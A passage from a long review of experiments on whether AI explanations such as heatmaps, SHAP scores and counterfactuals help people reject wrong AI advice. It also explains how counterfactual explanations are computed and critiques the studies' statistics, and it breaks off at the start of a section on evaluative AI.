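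In a third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 participants were in this condition, and each saw three wrong suggestions. Zero acceptances in 45 decisions is compatible with a true acceptance rate of several per cent. The blue path also appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it was practically an error message, and there is no reason for software that can recognise an illegal path to recommend it. The result is reassuring because it shows that people reject advice they know is wrong, but on most tasks no system can tell them when advice is wrong.

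A fourth experiment varied the reward instead of the effort. Each of 114 participants solved some hard mazes for one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, and its estimated effect was more than twice as large as that of the pay. Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected more wrong advice when they could earn a bonus, but they received instant feedback as well. The maze experiment gave no feedback during the paid mazes, so the higher pay reduced overreliance by itself. In a fifth experiment, 76 participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to use and on explanations for harder mazes.

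Vasconcelos and colleagues make a good case that people respond to how much effort checking takes. Their study doesn't show how often real explanations reduce that effort, because the researchers drew the paths themselves, without using a model, and made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The mistakes of real models often lack one.

### Better checking or more agreement?

Two of the better-known positive results include separate figures for right and wrong advice, so we can tell whether people got better at spotting the AI's errors or simply followed it more often.

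In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with the AI's verdict. Half of the participants also saw the reviews with words highlighted by LIME, a feature attribution method. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested people on tasks from their own jobs. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. About half also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas the AI had flagged as possibly defective. In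 the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They saw an AI score, either alone or with a heatmap of the regions that had most influenced the score.

The table shows how often people followed the advice, and the last column gives the gap between the two rates.

| Task and support | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
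|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 |
| Hotel reviews, with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 |
| Circuit boards, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Circuit boards, with heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |
| X-rays, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| X-rays, with heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |

The hotel figures include only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, while the figures for the other tasks include all cases. Levels therefore can't be compared across tasks, but the changes within each task are informative.

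With advice alone, the people judging hotel reviews were almost as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one. The highlights raised the rate of switching to right answers by nine percentage points and the rate of switching to wrong ones by only two. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not just follow the AI more, because that would have made them abandon more of their own right answers too. The figures support this conclusion, but the evidence is weak because the rise in switching to right answers was only just significant (p = 0.05) and the researchers did not test whether the gap between the two rates had grown.

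The practical benefit was also small. Participants who saw the highlights improved from 53.9% correct before the advice to 56.3% after it, while those who saw no highlights fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. Neither final figure was significantly better than what people had achieved alone. In the other fake-review experiment, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words helped nearly as much as highlighting the words that mattered to the model. Part of the gain here may also have had little to do with the AI's reasons.

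The heatmaps did help the factory workers check the boards. Workers' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on defective and faultless boards, was 96.3% with the heatmaps and 88.6% without them, and they found 93% of the defects rather than 82%. With the heatmaps, they followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and took no longer. On average, they also did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. But Senoner and colleagues did not test workers without any AI, so the experiment cannot establish complementary performance.

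The radiologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, but for a different reason. Those with heatmaps accepted more right advice but also more wrong advice, although Senoner and colleagues had expected the heatmaps to help experts overrule the AI's mistakes. The gap in the table grew by less than three points.

In the radiology study, the whole gain from heatmaps came from X-rays of healthy lungs. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, while the AI alone found 71.4%. The published averages imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays when they saw only the AI's score, and in about 23% when they also saw the heatmap. The AI did so in 7%. The heatmaps seem to have reassured cautious radiologists that there was nothing to see. That could spare some patients an unnecessary scan, but it mostly reflects greater use of good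 advice rather than better detection of bad advice.

All the figures for wrong advice in these two experiments depend on very few images. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Five different mistakes that were easier or harder to spot could have produced quite different rates, so the contrast between the two groups is suggestive but not firmly established.

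These results fit the cost-benefit account. A factory worker could compare the coloured spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist shown a coloured region still had to decide whether the shadow there was a lesion, which was the original problem. Expertise seems to have mattered less than one might expect. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no inspection experience, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the professionals, so perhaps most of the benefit came from knowing where to look.

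The factory heatmap is thus a model-focused explanation that is also actionable, because showing what the AI flagged as suspicious tells the inspector where to check. The same kind of heatmap showed the radiologists where to look, but it didn't make it easier for them to decide what they were looking at.

### Do people read the explanations?

Explanations can help only if people look at them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants had barely read them. Their analysis covers 283 people recruited online, who predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then again after seeing the suggestion of an AI that was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw feature attributions, presented as coloured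 cells in the table of student data, as a bar chart or as text.

In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before giving their final answer. The people who answered fastest were at least as accurate as those who took longer, probably because they were dealing with easier cases. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that was clearly wrong. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. But the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone who was shown it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had no reason to read further.

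People took about twice as long over their final answer when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, as the cost-benefit account would predict. But explanations are then unlikely to reveal an error that the user and the AI share, because users are least attentive when the AI confirms what they already think.

When the AI did disagree, longer explanations were more persuasive. Compared with no explanation, the odds that people changed their answer were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart and 6.5 times as high with the text, although all the formats conveyed the same kind of information. These estimates are very uncertain (for the text, the interval is about 2 to 22). Some of the difference could also come from the suggestions themselves, because people who saw no explanation or the coloured table received suggestions that the researchers had fixed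 in advance, while those who saw charts or text received the output of a real but deliberately weakened model.

The text was more persuasive, but it did not improve everyone's judgement. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read the text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when that answer was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong, so the text seems mainly to have given them a reason to agree. Among people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues can't say whether the experienced group understood the explanations better or was just more sceptical, and they report these subgroup figures without a statistical test.

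Trust is one possible reason why. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 participants to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone saw an AI's recommendation, and about half also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The AI would normally have been 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was wrong half the time. Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so they would have done better to ignore an AI this unreliable.

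After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Those who had seen explanations found it more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings related to people's mistakes. Perceived transparency had two opposite associations with overreliance:

- Among people with equal trust in the AI who gave it equal responsibility, those who found it more transparent accepted fewer wrong recommendations (a coefficient of −0.255).
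- People who found it more transparent also trusted it more and gave it more responsibility, and both attitudes went with accepting more wrong recommendations (+0.428 together).

The total is +0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent accepted more wrong advice overall. They also accepted more right advice, by almost the same amount (0.174), so they followed the AI more without being better at telling when it was right.

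Matschak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that explanations can cause overreliance by increasing trust. But they randomised only whether people saw an explanation, and measured transparency, trust and responsibility afterwards. Someone who had just followed the AI several times might have rated it as competent for that reason. The randomised comparison gives the claim little support, because the correlation between seeing an explanation and accepting wrong advice was 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. In the hotel-review experiment, trust was practically the same with highlights (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without them (4.45).

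## How does a counterfactual explanation work?

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed a decision, unlike feature attributions, which made up most of the explanations in these experiments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that people can do this without knowing how the model works inside.

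Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 0.05 × income − 0.08 × debt

where both amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves scores of 0.8 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and debt of 20 scores 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the bank refuses. A feature attribution that uses zero income and zero debt as its baseline reports +2.0 for income and −1.6 for debt. A counterfactual reports that an income of 48 would bring approval, or debt of 15. The score has to rise by 0.4, which takes 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 more income or 0.4 ÷ 0.08 = 5 less debt.

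With a formula this simple, a clerk who knew its form could work out the counterfactual from the attribution. If an income of 40 thousand adds 2.0 to the score, each thousand adds 0.05. This method fails when inputs interact, as in the earlier example of debt and employment history, so for most models software has to search for the counterfactual.

### Searching for the smallest change

The standard method looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

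λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's file, f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d is the distance between the altered file and the original. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises large changes to the file. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. The search needs only the model's outputs, but it runs faster if the software can also calculate how small changes in each input affect the score.

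Distance has to be measured on a common scale, because a $1,000 change in debt may be bigger than a $1,000 change in income. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and add up the results. If the deviation is 10 for income and 5 for debt, raising income from 40 to 48 is a distance of 0.8, and cutting debt from 20 to 15 is a distance of 1.0. The software would therefore report the change in income first.

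A low λ penalizes missing the target less than changing the file. In this example, λ = 10 gives an income of 46 and a score of 0.7, which the bank would still refuse. Raising λ to 100 gives an income of 47.8, and raising it to 1,000 gives 47.98. Wachter and colleagues increase λ in steps until the score is close enough to the target. A developer who needs the decision to flip can set the target slightly above the threshold.

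The choice of distance also affects how many inputs change. Adding up the changes, as above, tends to leave most inputs alone. Squaring them first tends to change every input a little, and here would suggest an income of about 44.9 and debt of about 18.0. This explanation is just as correct, but when a model has 30 inputs, changes to all of them are harder to explain to someone.

### Which changes are allowed?

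A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives the other output for the altered input, and *close* if the alteration is small. A counterfactual can be valid and close but still not make sense. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the first search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. A better distance measure brought the grades back into a normal range.

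Developers also require the altered case to be *plausible*, meaning that it should resemble one that could occur. One method, described in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), is to estimate how common different combinations of inputs are and exclude the rare ones. Plausibility matters for images, for example, because much the same search can find a change too faint for people to see that makes a model label a picture as something else entirely. The altered picture is valid and extremely close to the original, but it gives the user nothing to act on.

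*Diversity* means offering several different counterfactuals, because the closest one may not help a particular person. An applicant who can't earn more may still be able to pay off debt. Wachter and colleagues get a varied set by starting the search from different random points, which can lead to different solutions.

The last constraint limits the search to inputs that someone can change. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) generated counterfactuals for a model of Dutch house prices. They held the postcode, energy efficiency and monument status constant, required at least one bathroom, and ruled out construction dates after 2024.

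This constraint suits people who want to change a decision, but it can hide what an auditor needs to see. For two Black students in the law school example, the counterfactuals changed both the exam score and the student's race, which revealed that the model's predictions depended on race. A search restricted to changeable inputs would have left that out. (The reverse inference doesn't work. A counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the output.)

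### What the applicant and the clerk can do with it

The explanation gives the applicant recourse, meaning a target to work towards. The clerk learns how near the case is to the boundary and which figures to check. Here the recommendation holds unless the true income is at least 20% higher than the file shows or the true debt is at least 25% lower. If the file still lists a $5,000 loan that the applicant repaid last month, correcting the file reverses the recommendation. For another applicant with the same debt and an income of $47,500, an extra $500 of income would be enough to reverse it, so one bonus payment missing from the file could matter.

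Wachter and colleagues suggested that applicants use counterfactuals to look for errors in the data, but a clerk can do the same. Their method changes each input independently of the others. This is reasonable for finding errors, because a typing mistake in the debt figure does not alter the income figure, but less so for giving advice, because real actions often affect several inputs at once. Someone who pays off $5,000 of debt from savings also has $5,000 less in savings, which another model might count against them.

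Contesting a decision and seeking recourse can therefore require different explanations. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that an explanation for contesting a decision must be true to the model, while one for recourse must be true to the real-world process that the model predicts. If a model denies someone entry to an event partly because of their country of origin, a counterfactual showing that they would have been admitted with a different country of origin gives them grounds to object but no useful advice.

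The clerk can't learn from a counterfactual, even an accurate one, whether the boundary is in the right place. Suppose applicants with debts of 20 repay reliably once their income passes 38. The refusal is then a mistake, but the income in the counterfactual is still 48. It would also be 48 if such applicants repaid reliably only above 60. The clerk has reason to check the figures when a case is close to the boundary, but a model can also be badly wrong about a case far from it.

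### Changing the output without changing the outcome

Changing an input may also change the model's output without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict. If the applicant moves $5,000 of debt to a relative who doesn't report it to the bank, the score rises to 0.8, but the applicant still owes the money and is no more likely to repay the new loan. König and colleagues give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Cough drops might get an infected visitor through the screening, but the visitor would be just as infectious.

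They call a change in the model's decision *acceptance* and a change in the underlying fact *improvement*. A standard counterfactual requires only that the altered file reach the threshold. Their alternative looks for the least burdensome action that makes the real outcome, such as repayment, likely enough. It therefore recommends only actions that change causes of the outcome, such as getting vaccinated, and not actions that change its symptoms.

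König and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people, for whom they could calculate the effect of each action. In one simulation, an employer's model predicted programming skill from causes, such as a university degree, and from signs, such as activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Standard counterfactuals recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (recorded changes to code). Almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. The alternative method recommended a degree or work experience, which improved people's skills but took more effort.

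The alternative requires at least correct knowledge of what causes what, which banks and employers seldom have. The simulations had this knowledge built in, so their results show what is possible with it rather than what a bank could do now.

Advice that improves only the score may also stop working once many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied the effect of retraining a model on data that includes applicants who followed the advice. If many of them used tools that generate commits automatically, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill in the new data, and the retrained model rejects them. In a simulation based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate for people who had followed standard counterfactuals fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier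 than real improvements, so the figure illustrates a severe case rather than a typical one.

Acting on causes avoided the drop in the simulations, but it is provably not always safe. In one constructed example, the model rejects only applicants who have little ability to work independently, a quality it can't observe directly. When these applicants reapply with degrees, a degree becomes a weaker sign of competence, and the retrained model may reject everyone who has one.

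### Ranges and what-if tools

An applicant told to reach an income of exactly 48 might end up with 47.9 and be refused again. Interval counterfactuals allow for this by giving a range for each input. In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) search for the nearest set of ranges in which every combination of values gets the desired output. In their example, any salary between $50,000 and $54,200 would bring approval.

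The algorithm alternates between proposing a solution and looking for a nearby point that fails. Suppose the bank wants a box that extends 2 either side of the suggested income and 1 either side of the suggested debt. The algorithm starts with the ordinary counterfactual, an income of 48 and debt of 20. The worst corner of the box around it, an income of 46 and debt of 21, scores 0.62, below the 0.8 needed to pass. The algorithm adds the requirement that this corner of the box must also pass, searches again and moves the suggested income to 51.6. The worst corner is now an income of 49.6 and debt of 21, which scores exactly 0.8, so the search stops. The applicant learns that any income from 49.6 to 53.6 will pass, as long as debt stays between 19 and 21.

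This safety margin requires a larger change from the applicant, since an income of 48 would have been enough if debt stayed at exactly 20. A wider box would be even further from the original file. The upper limit could also mislead people, because this bank would also approve an income of 60. The method handles only numerical inputs and keeps categories fixed. It guarantees approval only from the current model, and Maragno and colleagues show that a box of any size can fail after a small change to the model.

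A what-if tool leaves the search to the user, who changes an input and sees the new output. The clerk could enter 15 for the debt and see the score rise to 0.8, then try a combination that no algorithm had suggested. This helps someone who already suspects a particular figure, but with many inputs it may take a long time to find a change that matters.

Some systems combine the two approaches. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot around a model that predicts the risk of heart disease. When a patient asks how to lower their risk, the chatbot runs a counterfactual algorithm on the factors that people can change, and it can offer other suggestions on request. A language model then checks whether the advice is practical. The researchers also recommend fixed rules to block harmful suggestions, because the algorithm might suggest intensive running to an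 80-year-old with a heart condition, or less exercise to an overweight young patient. If a rule alters a suggestion, however, the software has to run the new version through the risk model again to check whether it still changes the prediction.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can also write a counterfactual without a search. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could do this for their own predictions. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's prediction for all 1,920 possible combinations, so they knew exactly where its prediction changed. They then asked the model what would have changed its answer and checked the reply in a fresh conversation.

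When the models were asked only for a counterfactual, 97% of their replies on the income task were valid, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, chose the maximum for every feature in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, validity on the income task fell to 36%, because most of the changes were now too small. In the loan example, the first request might produce an income of 200 with no debt, and the second an income of 42, which scores only 0.5. Even when asked for a minimal change, the models found the smallest valid one only 15% of the time on average across all three tasks.

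The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, though Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. An invalid counterfactual is worse than one that proposes a large change, because it can lead a patient or applicant to work toward a target that won't change the model's output.

One remedy is to test each suggestion before showing it. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, do this with a system called iFlip, in which a language model writes counterfactuals for a separate text classifier. The language model might edit a film review so that the classifier labels it negative instead of positive. If the label doesn't change, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most or a written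 critique. The process stops after a set number of attempts or at the first success, because further editing sometimes undid a change that had worked.

On average, iFlip raised the rate of successful flips by 78.8% relative to three earlier methods, but the edited texts were 4.95% less similar to the originals. The trade-off was worse on some tasks. When Llama 3.3 70B edited news articles to change their predicted topic, a single plain request succeeded 42% of the time. Written feedback raised the success rate to 90%, but similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

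Most of the improvement seems to come from checking and retrying. With a smaller model on the same news task, a single plain request succeeded 31% of the time, and repeated attempts without feedback succeeded 74% of the time. The success rate was 80% when SHAP scores guided the attempts and 79% when the model was pointed to random words. Repeated attempts require much more computing. Three people rated iFlip's counterfactuals as more complete and feasible than those of two earlier methods, but they judged only ten news articles and did not use the explanations to make decisions.

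## Do counterfactual explanations help people reject wrong advice?

The most direct comparison between the two kinds of explanation comes from stroke rehabilitation. In *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to watch videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking, and to score the movement with the help of an AI system. One version showed which features of the movement had counted most towards the AI's score, and the other added counterfactuals. According to the abstract, the counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21%.

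The therapists averaged almost 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and the laypeople were university students. Both groups judged whether the patient's hand reached its target and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning backwards. For each case, SHAP picked the three most important features, and a chart compared their values on the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The counterfactuals were written sentences. In one example, the AI would have changed its score from 2 (full range of motion) to 0 (limited range) if one shoulder measurement and one elbow measurement had been lower, so a therapist who doubted the score could watch the elbow again.

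Everyone used both versions, in random order, and made eight decisions with each. They gave their own score first, then saw the AI's score and the explanation, and then gave a final score. Both versions therefore included a mild form of cognitive forcing, and any benefit from the counterfactuals was in addition to its effect. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in five out of eight.

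Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which falls when people put cases in the wrong category or miss cases that belong in it. When the AI was wrong, the therapists' F1 score fell by 8.6 points between their first and final answers with feature explanations alone, and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals added. The laypeople's score fell by 18.0 points with feature explanations alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals added. Counterfactuals therefore reduced the harm from wrong advice but didn't eliminate it, and the laypeople's scores fell much more than the therapists'.

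### Where the 21% comes from

The 17 participants made 136 decisions with each version, and they made 29 more right decisions with counterfactuals than without. That is the 21%. It is a net figure for all decisions, because participants accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs with counterfactuals but also rejected 10 more right ones. Separating the two gives a clearer picture:

| Group | Fewer wrong outputs accepted | More right outputs rejected |
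|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Everyone | 39 of 85 (46%) | 10 of 51 (20%) |

With counterfactuals, the therapists rejected more of the AI's wrong outputs, but also more of its right ones, by almost the same proportion. They made more right decisions mainly because most of the AI's outputs were wrong. If the AI had been right in five cases out of eight, the same change in behaviour would have led to slightly fewer right decisions. Only the laypeople seem to have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

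Even that result is doubtful, because the counts don't fit well with the F1 scores. If counterfactuals had stopped laypeople from accepting 28 of 50 wrong outputs, the F1 loss from wrong advice should have shrunk by far more than four points. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a mismatch this large suggests that participants' first answers, given before they saw any explanation, were already better in the counterfactual condition. Perhaps those videos were easier to score. The F1 losses are better evidence because they take the first answers into account, and they show an advantage of only four to six points. Lee and Chew's significance tests for F1 compare answers before and after the advice, so they do not show whether this advantage is larger than chance would produce.

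With only 17 participants, the study can suggest an effect worth investigating but can't establish its size. The therapists accepted 11 fewer wrong outputs, but that difference could come from just three people who each changed their response to about four of the five. The study also compares feature explanations alone with feature explanations plus counterfactuals, so it doesn't show what would happen if counterfactuals replaced the feature explanations.

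Participants also trusted the AI less with counterfactuals, rating their trust at about 45 out of 100, compared with 74 with feature explanations alone. The AI was right 37.5% of the time in both conditions. Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals help people estimate how accurate an AI is. But they tested only one level of accuracy, and when an AI is usually wrong, any loss of trust looks like good judgement. If the AI had been right in seven cases out of eight, a rating of 45 would have been much too low.

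### A larger test with loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared more kinds of explanation with many more people. They recruited 288 participants online, most of whom knew little about lending, and asked them to accept or reject loan applications. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its accuracy in earlier tests (83%). Four more groups saw all of this and one type of explanation:

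- three similar past applications, with the AI's decision on each
- SHAP scores for the applicant's details
- a rule, or anchor, that was enough to determine the AI's output
- three counterfactual versions of the application

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback. They then decided on eight more without feedback and earned a bonus of 12 pence for each right answer. The AI was right on only five of these eight. Unlike participants in the stroke study, they saw the AI's advice from the start.

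Cau and Spano had predicted that SHAP scores would lead to the most accurate decisions, but the results did not support this. The odds of a right answer were about 1.4 times as high with SHAP scores, and about 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals, as they were (apparently) with no AI. Neither result met the strict significance threshold (p < 0.01) they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They also found no significant differences when they compared the groups pair by pair. They write in the abstract that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy", which is more than these results support. The results also give no reason to think that counterfactuals lead to more accurate decisions than SHAP scores do.

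A further, unplanned analysis, which separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, is more favourable to counterfactuals. Assuming the reference group is again the people with no AI, those who saw counterfactuals had about 2.4 times the odds of a right answer when the AI was wrong, and about the same odds when it was right. A useful explanation should produce this pattern, in which people resist bad advice without becoming suspicious of good advice. But only three applications had wrong advice, and the comparison is with people who had no AI, not with people who saw another explanation. Across the five groups that saw the AI's advice, 72% to 85% of people still followed each of the three wrong recommendations.

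Participants also rated the difficulty of each decision on a seven-point scale. Counterfactuals made decisions with right advice feel about half a point easier relative to those with wrong advice. This could mean people sensed when the AI had made a mistake, but the ratings alone can't show that.

Even so, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores. Those who saw counterfactuals also rated the AI's recommendation and confidence as harder to understand than people who saw no explanation did, so counterfactuals seem to have made the rest of the display less clear. Cau and Spano cite similar findings by Chae and colleagues, whose participants performed better with counterfactuals but were less satisfied with them. They also cite Xuan and colleagues, who found that explanations people considered easy to understand could also be more misleading. A designer who chose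 explanations by asking users which ones they understood might therefore reject a type that helps them.

### More reliance on house-price estimates

Only 7% of papers that propose ways to generate counterfactuals include any test with users, according to a count cited by Röber and colleagues. Some earlier experiments found that single counterfactuals helped people understand a model better, while others found no improvement. Röber and colleagues therefore tested single counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each input. They randomly assigned 236 people to see one of these two types, SHAP scores or no explanation alongside an AI's estimates of Dutch house prices. They expected every type of explanation to help and interval counterfactuals to help most.

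For the first 20 houses, participants saw the details of the house, the AI's estimate and any explanation, and then estimated the price themselves. People with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer to the true price than people with no explanation, but people with single counterfactuals or SHAP scores did not. On a standardised scale, the improvements were 0.16 for intervals, 0.12 for single counterfactuals and 0.10 for SHAP scores, and the differences between them were not significant. The experiment therefore leaves open whether intervals are better, although the paper describes the result as clear evidence that they are.

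For the next 20 houses, participants predicted the AI's estimate without seeing it. None of the explanations significantly improved their predictions. Counterfactuals are supposed to show people how a model's output depends on its inputs, so the result suggests that people learned little about the model that they could apply to a new house.

In the last part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Large errors reduced their chance of winning a gift card. When all ten details of the house were shown, people who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanation. When the researchers hid three of the details, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanations made no significant difference.

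The extra reliance that intervals encouraged was probably better on average, because people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates than when they followed the AI. But the results don't show whether people followed the AI on the houses where it was more accurate than they were. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, which they acknowledge would be necessary to show whether the extra trust was justified. If intervals simply make an AI more convincing, they would also lead people to rely more on a bad model.

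### Checking advice and preferring an explanation

A counterfactual gives people something to check, but they don't necessarily check it. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their heart-disease chatbot with 34 people who had no technical knowledge of AI. Fourteen had little or no experience with chatbots, and the other 20 had used them before. Each person played a patient and used the chatbot for three tasks, such as finding out how to lower the patient's risk. The experienced users scored about 19% higher than the novices.

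The experienced users also examined the advice more closely. About 65% of them (13 people) used the system's interactive what-if charts to check the chatbot's recommendations, compared with 29% of the novices (4 people). The novices asked fewer follow-up questions and often just thanked the chatbot. One novice trusted the system because they hadn't noticed anything that would justify mistrust.

Bhattacharya and colleagues see this as a sign that novices may overrely on such systems, but say they did not measure overreliance. They found no false or harmful answers in the conversations, so novices who accepted the advice without checking it may not have been worse off. The study also had no version without counterfactuals for comparison. It shows that people with the least experience of AI may not use tools for checking advice, which is a problem for any explanation that depends on users taking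 action.

In *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), 17 people compared counterfactuals with causal explanations of events in a smart home. If a lamp turns on unexpectedly, a causal explanation gives the reason, and a counterfactual describes what would have kept it off. Participants liked the simpler wording of causal explanations and preferred them when short of time. They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to solve a problem.

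These preferences make sense, because someone who wants the lamp off needs to know what to change. But they don't show that counterfactuals help people reject wrong advice, because the home in this study followed fixed rules and gave no advice. People can also prefer the version that helps them less. Participants in the stroke study found the version without counterfactuals more useful, less frustrating and more trustworthy, although they accepted more wrong outputs with it.

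### Why might counterfactuals change people's decisions?

Lee and Chew believe that counterfactuals make people analyse the advice more closely, because they have to consider how the output could have been different. If this is right, people should reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice. In the stroke study, the laypeople's counts fit this pattern and the therapists' do not. One would expect the opposite, because the therapists knew far more about how to analyse a movement. When the AI was wrong, participants also agreed with each other less after seeing counterfactuals, whereas feature explanations had brought their answers closer together. This could mean that they were thinking for themselves, or that they were confused and guessing.

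Counterfactuals might also warn people when a case is close to the boundary between two outputs. Such a warning helps only if the AI's mistakes tend to be close to the boundary. In the loan experiment, the AI reported high confidence in two of its three wrong recommendations, so a warning about borderline cases would probably have missed those two. Participants could also see the AI's confidence, which shows more directly how secure a recommendation is. It influenced them strongly, with the odds of following the AI about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. If counterfactuals worked mainly as a warning about borderline cases, their effect should have differed between low and high confidence, but Cau and Spano found no significant difference.

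The house-price experiment is even harder to explain this way. A price estimate has no boundary between two decisions, so the researchers had to choose a target price for the counterfactuals, and they chose 50,000 below the AI's estimate. Participants could have learned from these counterfactuals how sensitive the estimate was to each detail, but not whether the AI was close to making a different decision.

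Counterfactuals may also work simply by requiring more effort. Participants in the stroke study took an average of 75 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 57 seconds without them. One therapist said the text could be confusing, and another said it made the assessment more work. If a system slows people down or irritates them, they might become less willing to accept anything it recommends, which would explain why the therapists rejected more right outputs as well as more wrong ones.

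Effort doesn't explain the loan results as well. Similar past applications appeared in almost the same layout as the counterfactuals and gave people about as much to read, but had no measurable effect. Spillner and colleagues found that long written explanations made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, so extra reading doesn't always make people more sceptical. The results of the unplanned loan analysis fit the idea that people analysed more closely better than they fit effort, but the therapists' results fit effort better.

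A direct test would compare real counterfactuals with random changes described at the same length, and with a simple indication of how close the case is to the decision boundary. If random changes worked just as well, the benefit would come from slowing people down. In the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random highlights did almost as well as real ones, but none of the counterfactual experiments described here included such a control.

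## Does evidence for and against each option work better than a recommendation?

The counterfactuals in these experiments all explained the AI's own answer. In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the user names a possible answer, or hypothesis, and the system gives evidence for and against it without having to recommend anything.

### How a session runs

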